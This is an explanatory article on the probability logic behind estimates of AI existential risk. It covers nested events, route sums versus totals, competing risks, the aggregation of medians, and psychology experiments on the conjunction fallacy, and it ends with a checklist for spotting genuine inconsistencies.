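# Mismatches between route-level and total probabilities in estimates of AI risk

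## What it means for risk estimates not to add up

Researchers, forecasters and company executives often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or a comparable disaster, by a given date. Many of them also estimate the probability of related events, such as one particular way it could happen, an earlier deadline or a less severe outcome. These numbers do not always fit together. Someone may give a narrow danger a higher probability than the wider danger that includes it. The probabilities of the separate dangers may sum to more or less than the overall risk. The overall figure can also change when a survey writer rewords the question. Some of these mismatches are errors of judgment and others are harmless, and telling them apart requires checking exactly which event each number refers to.

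In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios reported the exchange in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and, as GDN Online noted, did not explain how later systems would wipe people out. His figure covers every way it could happen, and he did not divide it by route.

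Giving even a single estimate like this commits a person to others. Hubinger's event has a cause (AI), an outcome (everyone dead) and a deadline (about 2036). Loosening any of the three can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. So anyone who puts more than 10% on this event must also put more than 10% on human extinction from any cause within the decade, and on AI killing everyone by 2100. They must also put more than 10% on an existential catastrophe from AI within the decade, a term that covers extinction and any permanent and comparably severe loss of humanity's prospects or control. Because Hubinger gave a floor and no ceiling, he could consistently put 12% on an AI-designed pandemic killing everyone by 2036, but not 7% on extinction from all causes together.

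Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets side by side two estimates that need not match, because they come from different people and describe different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers much more than extinction.

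### What a stated probability is

Statisticians call getting such numbers from people elicitation. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes it as expressing what an expert knows about an uncertain quantity in the form of probabilities. There are no past cases of AI destroying humanity from which to calculate a frequency, so the number can only be a personal degree of belief, an idea O'Hagan traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. A person who says 10% finds the event about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 10 of which are red.

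Hinton told CNN that people who estimate probabilities like these are "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark that Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes beside Hinton's own estimate. This is a fair warning about accuracy, but even gut feelings should follow the rules of probability, because estimates that together break those rules cannot all be right, whatever happens. Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti gave another reason to follow the rules. If someone will bet at odds that break them, a bookmaker can sell that person a package of bets that is certain to lose them money. Nobody collects on a bet about extinction, so the argument applies here only by analogy.

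A *route* is one way a catastrophe could come about, such as misuse, war or loss of control of AI systems. Scribner reports that experts worry about two broad routes, people weaponising very powerful AI and people losing control of it. The *stated total* is the probability a person gives, in answer to a single question, for the catastrophe happening by any route. "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, normally refers to a stated total. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

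Many published estimates give only a total probability or only route probabilities, so the two cannot be compared. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models one question and got a total probability from each, with a median of 10%. Each model also had to pick the most likely primary cause from a list of four, and 88% of the answers were loss of control. These data include no route probabilities. The 88% is a share of answers, so multiplying it by 10% to get 8.8% does not give the probability the models assign to loss of control. A model would give the same answer whether it considered loss of control barely the most likely cause or nearly certain to be the cause.

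*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite gap. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. The 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to do catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a far lower bar than extinction. If governments and organisations carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 21.5% to dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% to weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 of the 24 risks got at least 10%. Because the categories overlap, the estimates should not be expected to sum to a total probability, and those 18 sum to at least 180%, when no probability can exceed 100%. The paper states that the study did not assess the chance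 of at least one catastrophe.

### The two rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the standard axioms. No probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms imply two rules for risk estimates.

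**A special case cannot be more probable than the general case.** Two events are *nested* when one is a special case of the other. Call the general event A and the special case B. A happens either with B or without it, and it cannot do both, so

P(A) = P(B) + P(A without B).

The last term is never negative, so P(B) is at most P(A).

Suppose Anna estimates a 6% chance that a war fought with AI weapons will wipe out humanity by 2100, and a 4% chance that humanity will die out by 2100 from any cause. By her first estimate, the war kills everyone in six out of a hundred equally likely futures. Humanity therefore dies out in at least six of them, but her second estimate allows for only four.

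**The probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive routes must add up to the total.** Routes are *mutually exclusive* when at most one of them can happen, and *exhaustive* when the list leaves nothing out. Suppose Ben asks himself what the final cause of humanity's end would be, so only one answer can be true. He gives 3% to deliberate misuse of AI, 2% to a war between states using AI, 6% to loss of control and 1% to AI ending humanity in any other way. These add up to 12%, but when asked in a single question for the chance that AI ends humanity, Ben answers 10%. At least one of his five numbers has to change, but he can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

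Both conditions matter. If Ben had left out "any other way", his list could correctly have summed to less than his total, but not more. If his routes could happen together, their sum could correctly have exceeded the total. Survey writers can make the routes mutually exclusive through their wording. Kauk acknowledged in the prompt that causes can interact, but told each model to choose exactly one as the most important driver.

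### Three ways of failing to fit

The clearest kind of mismatch is giving an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, as Anna did. This can happen whenever one question adds a detail, an earlier deadline or a worse outcome to another. An added detail can make a story easier to believe while making it less probable, which leads people to make this mistake, known in psychology as the conjunction fallacy.

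The probabilities a person gives to separate routes to an AI catastrophe can add up to more or less than the total probability they give. When people judge the routes one at a time, the sum often exceeds the total, which psychologists call an unpacking effect. A sum below the total is equally inconsistent if the routes are mutually exclusive and cover every way the catastrophe could happen.

The rule about special cases also applies to totals that change with the wording. If two wordings describe exactly the same event, each event contains the other, so neither can be more probable and the two answers must be equal. O'Hagan showed that people's answers can change even when the wording doesn't. He gave people on his training courses some figures from the 2011 census of England and Wales and asked, in random order, for the probability that the number of Muslims was above 8 million and the probability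 that it was above 2 million. The roughly 90 people who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average to *both* questions than the roughly 90 who were asked about 2 million first, apparently because the larger number had stuck in their minds as a starting point.

Rewording a question often changes the event being estimated, in which case different answers are not a mismatch. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a Harvard book talk a question from a survey of AI researchers, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". A person who expects governments to intervene can coherently give the Harvard version a high probability and the original a low one.

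### Coherent numbers can be wrong

A set of probabilities is *coherent* when it obeys the rules of probability. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) distinguish this from correspondence, which is agreement with the facts. A perfectly coherent set of estimates can still be far from the truth. Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts p(doom) at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Each could make the rest of his beliefs consistent with his estimate, but they cannot both be close to the truth. Ben could likewise make his estimates coherent by raising the total to 12% or by lowering the routes until they add up to 10%, and either change could take him further from the right answer.

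Coherence is still worth checking because it is one of the few tests available in advance. Weather forecasts can be scored every day, but no one would survive to score a correct forecast of human extinction, and a forecast that has not come true yet may still do so. An incoherent set of estimates contains an error that anyone can find now, without knowing anything about AI, provided the events really are nested, exclusive or identical.

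### Whose contradiction is it?

Whether a mismatch shows that any individual gave inconsistent estimates depends on who answered which questions. *Experimental Design*, by Jhangiani, Chiang and colleagues, explains that each participant gets only one version of the question in a *between-subjects* design and all of them in a *within-subjects* design. Suppose one group's average estimate for the probability of extinction through an AI war is 6%, and a second group's average for extinction from any cause is 4%. The averages are inconsistent because extinction from any cause includes extinction through an AI war, but no participant has contradicted themselves, since none gave both estimates.

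This is more than a technicality. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, showed 527 people a single number each and had them rate how large it was by moving a slider with no figures on it. Those who saw −2 rated it larger, on average, than the others rated 2. The means were 2.37 and 1.58 on a hidden scale from 1 to 10. Presumably every one of them knew that 2 is the larger number. The likely explanation is that −2 brings other negative numbers to mind, and beside those it does not look so small. (In a more famous version people rate 9 as larger than 221, but Leong and colleagues found that this result came from the original 1-to-10 answer scale and reversed when they used the slider.)

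Size ratings are vaguer than probabilities because "large", unlike "10%", needs a comparison, but the same warning applies to both. A question about an AI war may bring to mind vivid scenarios that a question about extinction in general does not, so two groups asked different questions may consider different things. If people were randomly assigned to the groups and the gap is too big to be explained by chance, the experiment does show that the question affected the answers. To show that a person holds two incompatible beliefs, however, a researcher needs to get both answers from that person and compare them, because group averages and medians can hide the individual pairs.

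Within-subjects designs also have weaknesses. People who see both questions together may notice the connection and make their answers consistent, and the first answer can pull the second towards it. If the questions are asked at different times, people may change their minds in between. Kestin and Soares matched the answers that 89 people gave to the same question before and after the Harvard talk. After an hour of argument, 35 of them had changed their estimate, 29 upwards and 6 downwards. These changes are not incoherent, because the rules of probability apply only to beliefs a person holds at the same time.

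Most public estimates of AI risk are harder to compare than results from a between-subjects experiment, which randomly assigns people to groups. Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei answered different questions and were not randomly assigned to them. The experts in the Delphi study rated only the risks in their own fields, so the averages for two risks can come from different sets of people.

### Where parts and totals can be compared

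A handful of sources allow a closer check. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers several differently worded questions about extinction. Kestin and Soares report that 2,778 people answered the survey. Rob Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk two related questions about how AI might ruin the future. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked specialists in AI safety and governance to assume an AI catastrophe had occurred and divide the probability among several scenarios that might have caused it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, collected forecasts of extinction and of lesser catastrophes from subject experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives his estimates for individual existential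 risks and for the total. Joseph Carlsmith considered a single route, AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, broke it into a chain of steps and multiplied the probabilities.

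## When coherent estimates can still look inconsistent

Ben's four routes had to add up to his total because he asked for the final cause of humanity's end, and only one cause can be final. Many questions about AI risk allow for more than one cause. Researchers may ask people for the chance that misuse of AI causes a catastrophe, and then for the chance that loss of control does, without explaining how to count a future in which both happen. Coherent answers to such questions can add up to more than the total. The rules of probability still limit the excess, usually to a small amount when the probabilities are low.

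### How far the sum can exceed the total

Take a list of routes that leaves nothing out. The catastrophe happens whenever at least one route does, so the total cannot be smaller than the probability of the likeliest route. It cannot be larger than the sum either, because adding up the routes counts every catastrophic future at least once:

largest route probability ≤ total ≤ sum of all route probabilities.

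Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% from misuse and 6% from loss of control, and thinks there is no other route, can coherently give any total from 6% to 11%. The total is 6% if misuse causes catastrophe only in futures where loss of control does too, and 11% if the two never coincide.

The gap between the sum and the total has an exact meaning. Let N be the number of routes that happen in a given future. Each route adds 1 to N in the futures where it happens, so the average of N over all futures, written E[N], equals the sum of the route probabilities. That is true however the routes influence one another. The total counts each catastrophic future only once. A future in which three routes happen therefore adds three to the sum, one to the total and two to the gap between them, which gives

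sum − total = E[max(N − 1, 0)].

The right-hand side is the expected number of routes beyond the first. If the routes are mutually exclusive, N is at most 1, so the gap is zero.

Now suppose three routes each have a 20% chance and are *independent*, meaning that whether one happens makes no difference to the chance of the others. The probability that none of them happens is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, so the total is 48.8%, although the routes sum to 60%. The formula accounts for the 11.2-point difference. Exactly two routes happen in 9.6% of futures, with one extra route each, and all three happen in 0.8%, with two extra routes each, so the extra routes add 9.6 + 1.6 = 11.2 points to the sum.

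The gap nearly vanishes at lower probabilities. Five independent routes at 2% each give a total of 9.6% against a sum of 10%. For independent routes, the gap between the sum and the total is never more than half the square of the sum. This is because the gap equals the expected number of routes that happen beyond the first. If two routes happen, they make one pair, and if three happen, they make three pairs, so there are always at least as many pairs as routes beyond the first. The gap is therefore no larger than the expected number of pairs. When routes are independent, that number is found by multiplying the two probabilities in each possible pair and adding the products, which gives less than half the square of the sum. The gap is thus at most half a percentage point when the sum is 10%, two points when it is 20%, and 18 points when it is 60%.

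Even if Ben had meant four independent routes that could overlap, his estimates would still have been inconsistent. His 3%, 2%, 6% and 1% would then give a total of 11.5%, but he said 10%.

### Routes that happen together

Independence is a convenient assumption but probably a false one for AI. Careless development, for example, could make misuse, war and loss of control all more likely. But a shared cause has to be strong to change the total much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that development will be careless, that each of five routes then has an independent 4% chance, and that otherwise none can happen. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, and the total is 9.2%, just below the 9.6% for fully independent routes. If instead the routes are possible in only a tenth of futures, where each has a 20% chance, the total falls to 6.7%. In the extreme case, all five routes always happen together,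 and the total is 2% even though the route estimates sum to 10%.

People can also count one catastrophe under two headings. If terrorists use an AI system to design a pathogen, and the system then escapes their control and spreads it more widely than they wanted, the result is arguably both misuse and loss of control. Someone might give 5% to misuse and 6% to loss of control, with both figures including the same 3% chance of a catastrophe that is both. The coherent total is then 8%, three points below the sum. If misuse and loss of control were independent, the gap would be only 0.3 points.

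Overlap can justify a large gap, but only for someone who believes the routes overlap that much. Dividing the sum of the route probabilities by the total gives the average number of routes per catastrophe. For the three independent routes at 20%, it is 60 ÷ 48.8, or about 1.2. Someone who gives five routes 2% each and a total of 5% implies an average of two routes per catastrophe. That is possible, but many people would probably change one of their numbers if they realized this.

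### Routes that can strike first

Human extinction can happen only once, so a route that would have caused it in 2060 cannot do so if another route causes it in 2040. Medical statisticians call the same problem "competing risks". *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of men with prostate cancer, some of whom die of heart disease first. It distinguishes the risk of dying of the cancer if every other cause of death were eliminated (the "net" risk) from the risk with those other causes still present (the "crude" risk).

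For AI, the net risk is a *stand-alone route probability*, the chance that a route would lead to catastrophe if no other route could cause one first. The crude risk is an *actual route probability*, the chance that the route causes the catastrophe with all the others present. Only one route can come first, so actual probabilities describe mutually exclusive events and must add up to the total. In the clinical data analysed in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004), for example, deaths from breast cancer and deaths from other causes add up to all deaths. Stand-alone probabilities need not add up to the total, because each one assumes a different hypothetical world.

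Records from a French hospital show how large the difference can be. In *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis*, Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues (2012) followed 383 kidney patients in Lille who had started peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter. Patients could die on this treatment, move to dialysis by machine or receive a transplant. The researchers estimated the five-year probability of each outcome in two ways. The Kaplan–Meier method looks at one outcome at a time and treats patients who left for another reason as if they still faced the same risk as those who stayed. The other method treats the outcomes as competing with one another.

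| Outcome within five years | One outcome at a time | As competing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Death on the treatment | 50% | 30% |
| Move to dialysis by machine | 59% | 32% |
| Transplant | 39% | 26% |
| None of these | 12% | 12% |
| Sum | 160% | 100% |

The first column looks absurd as a list of what will happen to patients, and Beuscart and colleagues rightly object to reading it that way. But it gives the same total as the second column. The mistake is to add its percentages instead of multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome. Multiplying 0.50 × 0.41 × 0.61 gives about 12%, the share of patients who experienced none of the outcomes.

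The three AI routes with a stand-alone probability of 20% work in the same way. If they are alike in timing, each is equally likely to come first, so each route's actual probability is a third of 48.8%, or about 16.3%. If they can occur only in turn, one per decade, the actual probabilities are 20%, 16% and 12.8%, which also add up to 48.8%. A respondent who reports 20% for each route and a total of 49% makes no mistake if the question allowed a stand-alone answer.

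Timing matters more when the risks are high. Rozendal (2019), in *Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk*, points out that people often quote an existential risk conditional on no other catastrophe happening. A reader's comment on the post gives an extreme example, with a 90% chance of a biological catastrophe before 2030 and, failing that, a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe between 2030 and 2050. The total is 99%, of which 90 points are biological and 9 come from AI. If the order were reversed, AI would account for the 90 points. The effect is modest for smaller risks. As Rozendal notes, a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe lowers a later risk by a tenth of its size, and five routes that are alike in timing and have stand-alone probabilities of 2% each have actual probabilities of 1.9%.

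An actual probability can also fall without its route becoming safer. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* (2025) compares two patients, aged 50 and 80, whose cancer is equally deadly. The older patient is less likely to die of it, because something else is more likely to kill them first. Similarly, a forecaster who becomes more worried about an AI-designed pandemic in the 2030s should slightly lower their actual probability of extinction through loss of control in the 2040s, even if they don't expect AI to be easier to control.

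*Cancer outcomes research* (Kalager, Adami and colleagues, 2021) recommends real-world (actual) probabilities for planning health services and hypothetical (stand-alone) ones for many scientific comparisons. Neither measures how much removing a route would reduce the total risk. Removing one of the three 20% routes lowers the total from 48.8% to 36%, a drop of 12.8 points. That is less than the route's actual probability of 16.3%, because in some of the futures where it came first, another route would have occurred later anyway.

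### What one kind of probability reveals about the other

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that actual probabilities cannot be converted into stand-alone ones without an assumption about how the risks are related. An analyst therefore needs such an assumption to convert every survey to stand-alone probabilities and compare them on the same footing. Even a perfect record of when each person died, and of what, is consistent with infinitely many accounts of how long each person would have lived if they had faced only one risk. One of those accounts always makes the risks independent, so a good fit between the data and an independent model is no evidence of independence.

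Tsiatis also gave an example with two diseases that are not independent. In one setting, the true chance of dying of the first disease alone by age 10 (in arbitrary units) is 63%, but an analyst who wrongly assumed independence would calculate 86% from the same deaths. The Lille researchers found a milder version of the problem when they simulated two clinics whose patients had identical risks of death. Only one clinic offered transplants, and the Kaplan–Meier method gave it a higher death rate because healthier patients tended to get the kidneys and leave the calculation. With half the patients on the waiting list, the false difference reached 18 points after ten years.

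*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (2024) calls the independence assumption "untestable and unjustifiable" in a field with thousands of recorded deaths, and forecasts of extinction have no such records. Even without this assumption, a route's stand-alone probability must lie between its actual probability and the total, provided that removing the other routes would not change how or when it unfolds. The actual probability is the minimum because a route that causes a catastrophe first would also have caused one alone, and the total is the maximum because whenever the route alone would have caused a catastrophe, one happens by the same date anyway. A person who gives loss of control an actual probability of 6% and puts the total risk at 12% must therefore give loss of control a stand-alone probability from 6% to 12% to be coherent.

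The phrase "if no other catastrophe happens" is also ambiguous. It can mean that someone has blocked the other routes, or that we learn they did not happen. In the earlier example of five routes that threaten only a tenth of futures, blocking four routes leaves the fifth at its stand-alone probability of 2%. But learning that the four did not happen makes it more likely that we are in one of the safe futures, so the chance of the fifth drops to 0.9%. Two careful people who read the same survey question in these different ways could give answers that differ by about a factor of two.

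### Why medians do not add up

Surveys usually report a median, the middle answer when all the answers stand in order. Medians can break the addition rule even when every respondent obeys it. Here three people judge two mutually exclusive routes that cover every possibility:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Second person | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Third person | 10% | 10% | 20% |
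| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Each person's estimates are coherent, yet the medians for the routes sum to 20% and the median total is 10%. The mismatch can also go the other way. If three people each expect a catastrophe with 30% probability, but each puts the whole 30% on a different route, then every route has a median of zero and the median total is 30%. A survey could report that the typical respondent sees no danger from any particular route but a 30% danger overall, even though every respondent's estimates are coherent.

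The means add up in both cases, because the order of adding across routes and averaging across people doesn't matter. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) deals with the same difference between means and medians when combining voters' proposals for dividing a city's money. Every proposal adds up to 100%, and so do the means, but medians calculated separately for each item generally don't. The paper's solution is to add artificial votes and raise them until the medians sum to 100%. It avoids the mean because a voter can easily manipulate it by exaggerating. In a survey on extinction, a few people who answer 99% can distort the mean in much the same way, even if they aren't trying to. That is a good reason to report medians, but it doesn't justify adding the medians for separate routes.

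The gap between the sum of the route medians and the median total depends on how respondents disagree. If they differ only in general pessimism, so that anyone who gives one route a higher probability than another respondent does also gives every other route at least as high a probability, the same person can supply the median for each route and for the total, and the medians add up exactly. The medians can fail to add up when respondents worry about different routes.

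The use of medians can also explain only a limited gap between the routes and the total. At least half the respondents put a route at or above its median, so the mean for that route is at least half the median. If the routes are mutually exclusive, the mean total must therefore be at least half the sum of the route medians. For example, if a survey's route medians sum to 40%, coherent answers would have a mean total of at least 20%, so a mean total of 15% implies that at least one respondent was incoherent. Where individual answers are available, a better check is to add up each person's route probabilities and compare the sum with that person's own total.

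### Why medians cannot excuse a reversed order

If the same people answered both questions, this explanation cannot account for a special case having a higher median than the general case that contains it.

Suppose 101 people each give a probability for extinction through an AI war and another for extinction from any cause, and that all of them are coherent, so nobody gives the first a higher probability than the second. Let m be the median for extinction from any cause. At least 51 people gave m or less for extinction from any cause, so they also gave m or less for extinction through an AI war. The median for extinction through an AI war therefore cannot be above m. The same argument works for an even number of people and for any other percentile. The mean for extinction through an AI war also cannot be higher than the mean for extinction from any cause.

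A reversed pair of medians from a single group therefore proves that at least one member broke the rule, but not how many did. Medians in the right order can still hide individual errors. If three people give the special and general cases 5% and 3%, 1% and 4%, and 2% and 6%, the medians are 2% and 4%, although the first person's estimates are incoherent.

When different people answer the two questions, chance can reverse the medians. Suppose half the experts in a field would answer 1% to both questions and the other half, the pessimists, would answer 20% to both. If six of the ten people asked about war are pessimists, but only four of the ten asked about all causes are, the medians will be 20% for war and 1% for all causes. This looks like a serious inconsistency, but it takes only one more pessimist than an even split in the first group and one fewer in the second. Larger random groups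 make such a reversal less likely, and a statistical test can show how much less.

Skipped questions can cause the same problem in a survey that seems to have only one group. Suppose three people give 1%, 5% and 9% to the special case, and would give 2%, 6% and 10% to the general case. The medians would be 5% and 6%, which is consistent. If the third person leaves the general question blank, its median drops to 4%, below the special case's 5%. Analysts can avoid this by comparing only people who answered both questions. Published averages often do not allow that comparison, as with the Delphi study's 24 risks, which experts rated only in their own fields.

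### Missing routes and rounding

If a list of mutually exclusive routes is incomplete, the difference between the total and the sum of the routes is the probability of everything missing from the list. If the list is complete, a sum below the total is an error even if the routes overlap, because overlap and stand-alone answers can only raise the sum. Overlap and omission can also cancel out, so a sum that matches the total doesn't guarantee that the person thought the estimates through.

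*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* sensibly gives two totals. One does not explicitly depend on its estimates for six separate types of catastrophe, and the other combines those six estimates as if the types were independent. The totals might differ because the six leave out some types of catastrophe, because the types are not independent, or because the estimates are inconsistent. A reader who saw only one total would not know there was a difference to explain.

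Rounding can produce small gaps in either direction. If Ben had rounded everything to the nearest whole percent, his routes could have been 2.5%, 1.5%, 5.5% and 0.5%, which add up to exactly 10%. This is unlikely, since with random rounding errors, four routes overshoot their total by two points only about once in 400 cases. But many people round to the nearest 5% or 10%, and then a two-point gap isn't evidence of inconsistency. The estimates in Toby Ord's book are even coarser. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they should show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". A figure of 1 in 10, rounded to the nearest power of ten, can stand for anything from about 3% to 32%.

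Rounding can make a special case look more likely than the general case that includes it, but only if a person rounds the two answers differently. Someone who believes 7.0% for the special case and 7.4% for the general one might report the first as 7% and the second, rounded to the nearest 5%, as 5%.

### A checklist

1. Compare the outcome, deadline and assumptions behind each number. If they differ, only the rule for nested events may apply, and perhaps no rule at all.
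2. Find out whether the same people answered every question. If not, check whether chance or a different mix of respondents could have produced the gap.
3. If a special case is more probable than the general case and the same people answered both, someone made an error, unless uneven rounding explains it. This holds for individual answers, means and medians.
4. If the routes sum to more than the total, check whether the question made them exclusive. If it did, the excess is an error in one person's answers or in a group's means. If it did not, divide the sum by the total and ask whether catastrophes would plausibly involve that many routes on average.
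5. If the question asked for stand-alone probabilities, do not add them. For independent routes, multiply the chances of avoiding each one and subtract the result from 100%.
6. If the routes sum to less than the total, look for a missing route. When nothing is missing, overlap is no excuse.
7. If the figures are medians, go back to each person's own sum and total. Without the individual answers, a failure to add up proves little, unless exclusive routes have medians that sum to more than twice the mean total.
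8. Ignore gaps no bigger than the rounding could produce.

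## Experiments on how people judge parts and wholes

Overlap, stand-alone answers and medians can make coherent estimates look inconsistent, but people also make real mistakes when they judge probabilities. Psychologists have studied the conjunction fallacy and unpacking effects since the 1970s, mostly with questions about illness, politics and the weather. They still disagree about the causes, and their explanations lead to different predictions about AI surveys.

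### Details that make an event seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in 1983. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, using geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was more than three times as high.

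The effect was smaller for other questions. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall accompanied by a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people judge a scenario partly by how good a story it makes. A diplomatic break without a cause is hard to picture, and an invasion provides one. People also find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely the two events are together. The first probability is much higher and raises their estimate of the second. Tversky and Kahneman suspected the effect was weaker for oil because a large fall in consumption already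 makes people think of higher prices.

None of the forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland. The others read about it in the question, and it is reasonable to raise an estimate after learning of a plausible cause. The experiment therefore shows that professionals can overlook an important route to an event when the question doesn't mention it, but not that any of them would have ranked the two events in the wrong order after seeing them side by side.

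Many people judge it more probable that two things are true together than that one of them is true, even when they compare the options directly. Tversky and Kahneman described a fictitious woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

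Tversky and Kahneman found that doctors commit the conjunction fallacy even when judging medical cases. They gave 103 hospital physicians short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath but not partial paralysis. In direct comparisons of this kind, an average of 91% ranked the combination of the untypical symptom and a typical one as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. Discover Magazine's *What Happens When Medical Physicians Miscalculate Probabilities* describes a more recent survey of 215 physicians, who also committed the fallacy.

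The error is more common when the added detail fits the story. When Tversky and Kahneman left out Linda's description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the probabilities correctly. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the problem combined one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results don't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

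A special case can also come to mind more easily than the general one. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked other students about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

### Whether people misread the questions

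Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many of these apparent errors come from sensible readings of an odd question. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or fitting, and listeners usually assume that a speaker has a reason for every detail. Since Linda's politics are irrelevant to the mathematical answer, someone who is told about them may reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants to know which description suits her. A related objection is that "bank teller", next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", seems to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist.

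Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of this and tried several versions of the Linda problem:

| Version | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Students choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Students rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| The same, but "bank teller *whether or not* she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Students choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
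| Graduate students with several statistics courses rate each statement | 36% |

The third version should rule out the "not a feminist" reading, and the bet does not use the word "probability". The error was less common in both but still occurred. In the medical study, 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question said they had understood each symptom as one among others, as the researchers intended.

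Another experiment avoided the words "probability" and "and". With $25 at stake, students bet on a sequence of colours appearing in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green added at the front, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Yet 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because its share of greens was more typical of the die.

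Hertwig and Gigerenzer also expected the fallacy to vanish if people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking for frequencies does reduce the error a great deal. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second a higher figure. This fell to 25% when the questions asked how many of 100 men, and to 11% when the students also estimated how many were over 55. Costello and Watts (2012) review later work in *Surprisingly Rational* and report error rates of 20–40% with frequency questions and 10–50% in experiments with bets or clearer alternatives. Frequency wording, they add, can also eliminate the reversal in group averages. Misreading therefore probably explains a good part of the 85%, but a substantial minority of people still make the error when the question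 is clear.

Gigerenzer objected more radically that the rules of probability apply only to repeatable events. If so, no set of estimates about human extinction could be incoherent. Treating a probability as a degree of belief avoids this conclusion, and people also make these errors about repeatable events. In an experiment Costello published in 2009, 83 people judged how likely different kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland, including pairs such as "cloudy" and "cloudy and cold". Costello and Watts reanalysed the data and report that the conjunction fallacy appeared in 49% of the cases.

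### Judging the parts one by one

Engineers use fault trees to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. For a car that won't start, the branches might be the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems". If someone removes the ignition branch, its probability should move to "all other problems". In *Fault Trees*, published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". People also saw a kind of failure as more important when its branch was split into two. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, so whether a cause has its own branch seems to matter more than how fully the tree describes it.

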